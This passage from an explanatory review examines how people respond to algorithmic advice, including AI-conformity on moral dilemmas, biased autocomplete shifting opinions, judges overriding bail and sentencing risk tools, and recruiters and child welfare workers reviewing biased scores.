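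Other experiments found that training an algorithm can change people's choices. *Artificial intelligence ethics and intergenerational responsibility* reports that people chose more generously when they knew that the algorithm they were training would affect later participants' payoffs. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People changed their responses to teach an AI the habits they wanted it to have. In the selfish-defaults experiment, by contrast, supplying an algorithm with training data made no significant difference. These results are compatible if the effect depends on whether people think their own answers will count. They also mean that training data can misrepresent people's ordinary preferences even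 when nobody has shown them a default.

### Moral advice and opinionated writing

Defaults and labels usually come without reasons. Language models can also give reasons, which may make them more persuasive on moral questions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the length of lines after hearing a group of actors do so. The new study gave 165 participants in Russia 18 "trolley" dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some of the participants answered alone as a control group.

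One group of participants heard actors on a video call answer the dilemmas before they did. A second group heard a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an autonomous AI, and a third heard the same kind of voice add a sentence or two of moral philosophy to its answer. A hidden assistant played the recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that went against accepted norms and the control group's typical responses.

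Venerina and colleagues measured how far participants' answers were from the predicted conforming ones, so a lower number means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. Giving reasons gave a single AI nearly as much influence as the human majority, and the difference between the two AI conditions was large (d = 0.80).

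It isn't clear that this has much to do with AI. No group heard the same reasons from a single person, who might have been just as persuasive. The figures also compare the three sources with one another, so they do not show how far an AI answer without reasons moves people from what they would have said alone. In the South Korean pension experiment, a short explanation had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the AI. Reasons might have counted for more here because people can offer little besides reasons to support a moral judgment, whereas an investor can judge a portfolio by its likely returns.

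Writing assistants bring the same kind of influence into everyday work. Writers review an algorithm's output each time they accept or ignore a suggested phrase, which they do dozens of times in a single text. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions (2026)*, hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

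A larger follow-up on weightier questions, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing in schools, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. People's writing and their answers to a later survey both moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them did not notice. The assistant had stopped making suggestions by the time of the survey, so the effect lasted beyond the suggestions. In the shared-resource game, the effect of a default ended when the default did. The difference may be that these writers had spent several minutes arguing for the suggested view.

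The researchers also tried telling people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, since both methods can protect people against misinformation. Warnings did help the students classifying tissue images, but unlike those students, a writer who distrusts a suggested sentence about the death penalty has no image to recheck.

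Removing openly political suggestions would not solve the problem either. *Reactive Writers (2026)*, a study of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant, notes that even models that seem neutral have systematic political and moral leanings, and that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer. An assistant continuing a sentence about school testing could mention stressed pupils or neglected ones, and a writer may accept either without noticing that it favours a side.

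## What do judges do with risk scores and recommendations?

Most of the experiments described so far took participants less than an hour, and little depended on their answers. American judges use risk tools when deciding whether people wait for trial at home or in jail. Kentucky has assessed defendants with an algorithm since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

### From a score to a recommendation

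By law, a judge setting bail should choose the lightest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. To turn risk scores into advice, somebody has to sort them into levels, such as low, moderate and high, and decide what a judge should do at each level.

In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed the defendant after booking, calculated a risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge heard the risk level but not the score, and decided in a few minutes. Reporting the level was optional until June 2011, when a new law required it and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the default by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

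This default was much more lenient than the judges. Albright calculates that 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature applied the default to scores below 14, but matching the judges' existing practice would have meant applying it only to scores below 4. Kentucky therefore shows how far judges follow a legislature's preference when they do not share it.

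### Either side of the cut-off

Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but judges received a recommendation of leniency only for those with 13. After the law took effect, judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants just above this cut-off and were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive it for those just below.

The recommendation did not cause all of that gap. The judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other. Defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction too, at about 60% compared with 40%. Both differences already existed before the law, when no case came with a recommendation. Albright therefore measured the same gap in cases from March to June 2011, found that it was 6.5 points, and subtracted it:

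effect of the recommendation = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

The 6.2-point estimate may be slightly too high. If some judges didn't hear the risk level before the law, the gap before the law understates the effect of the word "high". Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimate to no less than 4.6 points. Judges waived money bail in 16% of cases just above the cut-off, so an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 points is a rise of 30–40%.

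That range accounts for the unknown effect of the label but not for chance, so the true uncertainty is wider. The "before" figures also come from less than three months of cases.

Albright's other check avoids the problem of labels by looking at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges learned nothing new from hearing "low risk". Before the law, judges had waived money bail for 66% of these defendants, and the law raised that by about 15 percentage points. The recommendation must therefore have affected judges in some way other than informing them about the defendants, perhaps by protecting them from blame if a release went wrong.

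Two other studies that Albright cites suggest that advice has an effect of its own. In one, officials had sometimes miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended, and the mistakes influenced the sentences judges gave. This resembles the experiment with loaded dice, except that the sentences were real. In the other, US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, and the release rate fell by half. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, which may account for some of the fall.

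### How judges can respond to a default and still overrule it

Albright also compared all low- and moderate-risk cases, not only those near the cut-off, with high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, while the high-risk share did not rise similarly.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who wrote the American Constitution Society brief cited earlier, describe the same reform very differently. They report that the median Kentucky judge waived money bail for only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the default about two thirds of the time.

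Both accounts can be right, because Albright measures how far judges moved from their earlier practice, while Stevenson and Doleac measure how far judges remained from the legislature's default. The table uses Albright's estimates to show both distances. The last column shows what remains after adding the rise to the earlier rate.

| Cases | No money bail before the law | Rise due to the law | Default still overruled |
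|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 60% | 15 points | 25% |
| All low and moderate scores | 31% | 15 points | 54% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10 points | 72% |

Judges overruled the default most often for defendants with 13 points, yet leniency also rose most in proportion for this group, by more than half. The absolute rise was small, because few of these defendants had received leniency before. If every judge had followed the default, the share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail would have risen by 69 percentage points, from 31% to 100%. It rose by 15 percentage points, about 0.2 of the possible increase (the pass-through rate).

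The table's average of 54% is lower than the median judge's two thirds. One likely reason is that the median counts every judge equally, while in Albright's data 114 of the 433 judges handled 97.5% of the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some judges waived money bail for more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did.

The two studies may also cover different periods, and the reform's effect faded. Stevenson and Doleac found that the release rate fell below its pre-law level within a couple of years. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of Kentucky's initial gain had disappeared by early 2016.

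The release rate never rose by more than a few percentage points, partly because some of the defendants who newly avoided money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

### Who received the leniency?

Kentucky's law gave the same recommendation to everyone with the same risk level. In a 2024 version of the study, Albright found that the recommendation raised the share of defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with the same score about equally. Afterwards a gap opened, but only at scores where the recommendation applied.

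Black defendants had higher scores on average, so the recommendations slightly favoured white defendants. If judges had always followed them, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

The gap would have shrunk if judges had overruled recommendations at the same rates for both groups. Judges overruled about 54% of lenient recommendations and waived money bail for about 16% of defendants just above the cut-off. With those rates for both groups, the formula given earlier puts the final gap at 3.3 × (1 − 0.54 − 0.16), or about 1 point. A better estimate would be somewhat higher, because Black defendants also had higher scores within the recommended range, and judges overruled the default more often at higher scores. But this difference in scores could hardly explain a gap of 9.3 points.

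Most of the racial disparity arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone, not because judges overruled the default when a defendant was Black. When Albright compared Black and white defendants who had the same judge, the difference in the law's effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases, and both waive money bail for 30% of defendants. Five of the first judge's defendants and 30 of the second's are Black. After the reform, the first judge waives money bail for 50% and the second for 35%, and neither considers race. Across both courts, 44% of white defendants now avoid money bail, compared with 37% of Black defendants, even though a review of either judge's decisions alone would reveal no bias.

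Judges' responses to the recommendation were, on average, 4.1 points smaller when the share of Black defendants in their caseload was 10 percentage points higher. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect less political protection from a recommendation. Geography could also explain the relationship, which is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

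Albright first reported in 2019 that judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white ones, according to The Intercept and *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website. The main text of the 2025 version omits the racial comparison, so the 2024 version remains the fullest account of it.

Both groups gained from the law, but the disparity between them grew. A court that checked only whether Black defendants received more leniency than before would have called the law a success.

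### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing statewide in 2002. Its prisons were filling up after an earlier reform lengthened sentences, and the legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% of non-violent offenders. Those facing jail could be diverted to probation or a community sanction, and those facing prison could be given either of these or a shorter term in jail. Courts used the tool for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who would otherwise have gone to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines.

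Stevenson and Doleac found almost no change in the overall rates. The diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%, and the incarceration rate from 81% to 82%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, the strictest judges about 20%, and the most lenient almost 70%.

Judges may make some of these overrides out of necessity rather than preference. They can divert someone only if a treatment programme or probation service has room, and some judges feel that their area lacks such alternatives. But Stevenson and Doleac note that diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties.

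Although the totals stayed flat, offenders with low scores also received somewhat shorter sentences and those with high scores somewhat longer ones. *Man and machine* summarizes Stevenson and Doleac's fuller 2024 analysis, which found that the effect of the tool's advice weakened over time. The departures linked to age, marital status and employment, mentioned earlier, made sentences more lenient, while those linked to race tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants.

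*Man and machine* suggests that the result for race may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. That is plausible, but judges also see information that researchers don't, and some of it may differ between Black and white defendants. Whatever the cause, these departures from the advice left Black defendants worse off than consistent use of it would have.

Age is a clearer case of conflicting values. Young people reoffend more, so a risk tool gives them higher risk scores. Sentencing judges have traditionally been more lenient with young offenders because they consider them less blameworthy. Virginia's judges remained lenient with them after the state adopted a risk tool, which reduced the tool's effect on them. Young defendants still fared worse relative to older ones than they had before. Racial disparities did not fall.

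Leniency towards the young is a mistake if the aim is to predict crime, but if the aim is to punish people according to their blame, the tool's treatment of them is the mistake. According to a simulation in the 2024 analysis, if judges had always accepted the tool's recommendations of diversion, Virginia would have had shorter sentences and less incarceration, with slightly more reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature had asked for.

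### Do judges know better than the algorithm?

Bail decisions provide a better test of whether overrides correct mistakes, because the law limits what judges may consider. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could detain someone only because of the risk of pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime), not as punishment.

The researchers had to separate judges who predict badly from judges who simply prefer to release more people or fewer. They did so by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

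effect of overriding = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. If the judge detains one of those 80, the judge must have released someone with a higher score. That exchange reduces misconduct only if the person with the higher score was actually the safer of the two. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm would release the same 80 people, so the amount of misconduct would be the same.

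Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of cases, which gave strict and lenient judges similar defendants. The lenient judges released many people whom the strict ones would have detained, and the researchers could see from the records how those people behaved. They followed the trend from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given score were released.

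Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all judges chose their overrides no better than chance, and another 20% or so did better than chance but still worse than the algorithm. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the 2025 version, published in the Review of Economic Studies.

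The more skilled and less skilled judges had similar demographics, politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, and the extra detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

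In a survey, the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, while the skilled judges said they gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. The skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the skilled group is about six people. I wouldn't choose judges by their former jobs on that evidence.

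Still, the study shows that how often judges override recommendations reveals little about how well they do it. If a skilled and an unskilled judge each overrode a quarter of recommendations, an agency could not tell from those rates alone which judge was better.

### A trial with random assignment

The Dane County trial in Wisconsin provides the strongest evidence on what happens when a judge receives a risk assessment, because it randomly assigned which cases came with one. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (latest version 2025) analyzed the results. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors. More than 40 US counties use it.

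*Man and machine* reports that the trial covered 1,891 cases. It found that giving the judge the assessment made no significant difference to how often the judge was harsh on people who would not have reoffended, or lenient with people who would. This was true for both sexes and across racial groups.

The review adds that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. This may not reflect much influence, since the counts given earlier suggest that the judge would have agreed with most of them anyway.

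Because the decisions changed so little, error rates could not have changed much either. A trial of this size, with outcomes that occur in about 30% of cases, would also usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about 6 percentage points. The null result rules out a large improvement or deterioration, but not a small one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge's unaided decisions with the results of following the tool's recommendations alone. Following the recommendations would have misclassified more people and led to unnecessary cash bail more often. This judge was therefore often correcting a mistake when overriding a recommendation of cash bail.

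This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study, where the algorithm beat most judges, but the two studies made different comparisons, as well as covering different places and tools. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, including the threshold at which it recommends cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still have a threshold that is too harsh. A judge who overrides such a tool mostly towards leniency can reduce unnecessary detention without being any better at telling who is dangerous.

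### How often do overrides correct the tool?

Judges don't appear to follow risk tools blindly. *Man and machine* concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far, and finds no sign of over-reliance. Similarly, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes consistent evidence from interviews and observation in courts that judges and court staff hold mixed opinions of the scores and that some use them far more than others.

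"Modest" may slightly understate the effect. One meta-analysis in the review pooled 22 studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, which would lower a rate of 40% to about 30%. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the real effect could be much smaller. The review does not cover Albright's work, which found that a recommendation can change decisions even when the judge already knows the score.

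It is reassuring that judges don't over-rely on the algorithm only if they override it for good reasons. No study can sort individual overrides into corrections and mistakes, because when a judge detains someone, we can't observe what that person would have done if released. The mid-Atlantic figures come closest to an answer, but they are shares of judges rather than of overrides. One judge in ten improved on the algorithm's predictions by overriding it. The other nine must sometimes have been right to override it, but their good overrides did not make up for their bad ones.

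Judges' own preferences explain much of the rest. Kentucky's judges moved only about a fifth of the way from their own practice towards the legislature's default, and most of their overrides kept money bail for people who would have faced it before the law. They overrode the default for more than half of all low- and moderate-risk defendants, and still did so for about one in four of those with no risk factors. Some judges may have had a sound reason to think a particular defendant would flee, but they are unlikely to have had one in so many cases.

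Some of the preferences that judges restored are defensible, such as leniency towards young offenders in Virginia. The Kentucky legislature's preference for less money bail is defensible too, but the state's elected judges mostly set it aside. Nobody intended the racial gap that followed. It arose because hundreds of judges each decided how seriously to take the same recommendation, and a court would have found it only by comparing their decisions across the state.

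## Where has human review reduced bias?

The best evidence that human review can reduce bias comes from a Danish job portal and two American child welfare agencies. A narrower gap between groups doesn't prove that reviewers caught any bias, though, because reviewers also narrow the gap when they override the algorithm often and without regard to group.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also finds candidates for employers. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each job. Since 2023, software has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates before they start searching. They can skip the list and run their own search, or they can review it, contact anyone suitable and then search for more candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* compares these two approaches across 58,765 jobs over 27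 months.

The study measures gender balance with the conditional demographic parity ratio:

ratio = share of eligible women selected ÷ share of eligible men selected

A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance, and 0.8 means that women's chance was 80% of men's. In the main results, "eligible" means only that the person's CV was online, not that the person was qualified for the job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. For example, if an employer wants an electrician, most suitable candidates will be men, because men wrote 81% of the electricians' CVs.

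| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone, all 100 recommendations | 0.64 |
| Software alone, top recommendations only | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters, searching after they skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters, searching after they assessed the list | 0.88 |
| Recruiters, list and later search combined | 0.85 |

The second row takes as many top recommendations for each job as recruiters actually contacted, which makes it the fairest comparison with their choices.

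The ratio rose from 0.65 among the listed candidates recruiters looked at to 0.79 among those they contacted, so the women they looked at were about 1.2 times as likely as the men to be contacted. Dilution cannot explain this rise, because contacting both sexes at the same rate would have left the ratio unchanged. The software had ranked women somewhat higher within its list, and following that ranking would have produced perhaps two fifths of the rise without any correction by recruiters.

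Recruiters' preference for women at this stage is odd, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender. The researchers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, perhaps without realising it, but recruiters would have had to guess who was a woman. Another of their suggestions explains the result better. Recruiters could see names and photos until 2021, and the software may have learned its own preference from that period. If so, recruiters now produce fairer lists partly because they can no longer see those details.

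The study's main conclusion, that people and software together do better than either alone, is less secure. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job looked, so the jobs where they used it already differed from the jobs where they didn't. On jobs where recruiters assessed the list, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71. The average for all jobs was 0.70, so the ratio for skipped jobs must have been about 0.68. That difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 gap between the combined route and unaided search. (The study's text gives this gap as 0.063, but its table implies 0.041.) The comparison of recruiters with software, 0.85 against 0.71, doesn't have this problem because it uses the same jobs for both.

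The 0.88 for searches made after assessing the list may also reflect who was left to find. Recruiters had already contacted the best matches from a list that leaned towards men, so the remaining suitable people may have included more women.

Considerable imbalance remained after review. In 74 of 87 job categories, recruiters contacted a smaller share of the women with CVs in that category than of the men. Women's contact rate was 0.59 times men's for electricians, 0.73 times for childcare, where women wrote 64% of the CVs, and 1.39 times for senior executives. These figures combine all the routes, so it is unclear from them whether reviewing the software's list narrowed the gap within any occupation. More balanced selections drew very slightly more positive replies from candidates, so their quality did not seem to suffer in the candidates' view. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

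### Catching a faulty score

A technical fault at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline created a natural experiment. During the first year and a half after the county introduced its risk tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories and showed workers the wrong score. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did.

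Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% otherwise. The extra investigations were well targeted, since the agency later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others it investigated in this range.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and noticed them mainly at the top of the scale, where a score triggers the "mandatory" label. They investigated 66% of all calls with that label and 57% of calls that had received it by mistake. Some of those families would have faced an investigation anyway, so we can't tell from the 57% how many investigations the label caused.

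Workers could make these targeted overrides because they had heard the call and could open the records that the tool had misread. An attentive person can see that a low score contradicts a family's long history. A preference that a tool has learned from accurate records produces no such contradiction, so catching this fault is weak evidence that the same workers would notice a racial bias.

Workers did not have to notice the fault to correct it, because someone who reads the file and gives the score little weight will reach much the same decision whether the score is right or wrong. But workers did give the tool some weight, since their decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely after it was introduced than before.

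This depended on workers who could assess a family without a score, many of whom had learned to do so before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without scores. The agency could become worse at catching faulty scores as the senior workers leave.

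### Did workers target the racial gap?

Allegheny County's workers more than halved the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children that the tool alone would have produced. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) first made this comparison with data that the county later replaced, and found a gap of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 with workers deciding. Because the tool never decided alone, they assumed that every child scoring 15 or more would be investigated. This cut-off produced the second-largest gap of those between 10 and 20, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at all of them.

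Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors, who said they weighed everything they knew about a family and adjusted for the tool's limitations. An article by the research group GroupLens, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant. If Black parents are more likely to have old records of this kind, ignoring those records would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race.

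The original figures suggest that this reduction came from workers reversing many of the rule's decisions in both directions, rather than from targeted correction. The rule would have sent 71% of Black children for investigation. Workers investigated about 62% of Black children, made up of 48.6% whom the rule would also have investigated and 13.2% whom it would have left alone. They therefore reversed 32% of the rule's decisions to investigate a Black child and 45% of its decisions not to. Had they reversed decisions about white children at the same rates, they would have investigated 57% of white children, and the gap would have been about 5 points. They investigated 53%, leaving a gap of about 9 points.

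Overriding the tool this often, if done even-handedly, would therefore have narrowed the gap by more than it actually narrowed. Compared with even-handed overriding, the workers' choices favoured white families by about 4 points. This isn't necessarily due to bias on their part, since Black children's scores were higher on average even among those above the cut-off, and the calls may have differed too. Either way, the workers could have narrowed the tool's gap simply by making many of their decisions on grounds other than the tool's score.

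It is also unclear whether narrowing the gap reduced accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, Stapleton and colleagues put the tool at 48.4% and the workers at 50.4%, and they no longer think the evidence favours either. A decision to investigate counted as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and an investigation can itself affect both outcomes.

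### When the tool corrects the workers

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since nobody designed it to run without people. They asked instead what the tool did to the workers' own disparity. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool.)

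One study compared 79,725 reports, mainly of child neglect, from before and after the introduction of an algorithmic tool. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months of a report fell by 1.7 points, or roughly half. These estimates assume that the gaps would otherwise have stayed the same, and the trends in investigations before 2016 are consistent with that.

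Most of the change came from the highest-scoring reports, where investigation had become the default. Workers narrowed the gap by following the software more often, which is the reverse of what human review is supposed to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of the highest-scoring cases rose for both races, and slightly more for white children, so the narrower gap did not necessarily mean fewer investigations of Black families.

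The tool and the workers could each offset some of the other's disparity because the two disparities came partly from different cases. However, the size of the tool's contribution is uncertain. Stapleton and colleagues, who counted children instead of reports and covered fewer years, found that the gap fell by less than one point after the tool came into use.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* describes a trial of a similar tool, under better conditions, in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and a random draw determined whether a team could see a family's score. The score used past records, but not the new allegation, to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. No score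 triggered an automatic investigation.

Children in families whose score was visible later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, though the estimate is uncertain, ranging from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index.

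Teams achieved this without investigating more families. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and in both cases this share hardly varied with the score. But they seem to have picked better cases when they could see it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score.

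The likely explanation is that the workers had information the tool lacked. A child with no history could get a low score even when there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires them to investigate. A child with a long history might get a high score after a caller described nothing the law counts as abuse. Because the score summarised the child's history, teams may have had more attention left for the current situation. They mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in their notes more often when they could see the score. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where workers noted uncertainty or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

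When teams couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar one. When they could see it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. This result is uncertain because the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had little more than 20. The comparison also relies on the tool's own scores, so it would be misleading if the tool underestimated the danger to Black children. The researchers saw no sign of extra harm to these children, but they could easily have missed it in such a small sample.

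The researchers have also corrected findings from earlier drafts. Those drafts reported highly significant reductions in the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but the significance was due to a software error. The estimated reductions are still large, at 50% to 80%, but are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Another draft suggested that seeing the scores made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result came from including 544 children whose teams had never used the tool.

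The trial could not directly test whether workers correct the tool, because law and practicality ruled out a third group in which the tool decided alone. The researchers instead used simulations to estimate what would have happened in such a group. In these simulations, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated disproportionately under the tool alone, and workers prevented this. The evidence that workers correct the tool is therefore weaker than the randomised evidence that the tool helped workers.

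### Lists with equal numbers of men and women

An organisation can also remove the software's imbalance before a reviewer sees it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* summarises a 2019 experiment by Peng, Nushi and colleagues in which people assessed lists of candidates that the researchers had balanced for gender. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others it persisted because the people choosing had their own strong preferences.

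If the software recommends men and women at the same rate, reviewers who override it even-handedly leave the rates equal, so any systematic gap in the final choices must come from the reviewers. Suppose a list contains ten men and ten women with similar qualifications, and a reviewer interviews four of the men and two of the women. The reviewer has introduced a two-to-one imbalance. Similarly, the German professionals in the European Commission's experiment kept favouring German applicants even when the software ignored nationality.

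Balanced lists and hidden names therefore address different sources of bias. A balanced list guarantees that women reach the reviewer, who can still reject them for being women. Hiding names makes that harder, but if the software leaves suitable women off its list, the reviewer has to search for them, as Jobindex's recruiters could.

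## Why do competent reviewers let biased recommendations through?

Carelessness alone can't explain why the recruiters in the CV task reproduced most of the software's racial preference. They could tell a good CV from a bad one, and they kept the unqualified applicant off 85% of their shortlists.

### A bias that no single case reveals

When software rejects a woman, her file usually contains something that could justify the rejection. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes that the evidence in specific cases is often ambiguous and distinguishes people's ability to detect discrimination from their tendency to assume it. A reviewer who suspects every rejection will catch more of the discriminatory ones but also overturn many sound ones.

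The alternative is to count. Suppose software recommends 50% of men and 40% of women with similar qualifications. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer needs this many cases from each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The formula gives about 385 men and 385 women. Someone who reviewed 20 applications a week, half of them from women, would need about nine months to see that many and would have to keep a tally. With only 20 men and 20 women, the reviewer would detect the gap about one time in ten. Larger gaps are much easier to find, and if the rates were 75% and 25%, about a dozen cases from each group would be enough.

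People can miss a pattern even when they have all the data. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes studies in which students read about pay and performance at an invented company that discriminated by sex in all ten departments. Half saw all the data in one large table, and half saw one department at a time. Those who saw the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination. Most human review resembles the department-by-department format, with even less information shown at once.

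Some discrimination is visible in a single comparison. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* also used a company with ten departments, and found that people easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They found it harder to notice unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned more, but not by as much as their qualifications deserved. A recruiter should likewise notice if software ranks a man above a plainly stronger woman on the same screen. In the CV task, the qualified candidates were about equal, so no ranking of them looked wrong.

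Which bias a reviewer suspects also depends on what they see. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports that people judge discrimination differently when shown who was accepted than when shown who was rejected. They expect equal numbers in the group they see and overlook what they could infer about the other group. Suppose 30 men and 10 women apply and half of each group is accepted. Both lists then have 15 men and 5 women, so the accepted list looks biased against women and the rejected list looks biased against men. A recruiter who sees only a shortlist could therefore suspect a fair program of bias, or trust an unfair one whose shortlists happen to be balanced.

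Information about how the software was made may not help much either. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people saw a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, all the happy faces in the training data were white and all the unhappy ones were Black, and participants failed to notice the bias. They relied instead on how well the system performed for each race. Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black, so a reviewer's own background may matter. Recruiters would find it harder to judge software by its performance, because a mislabelled smile is easy to see but they rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

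### When following the tool is sensible

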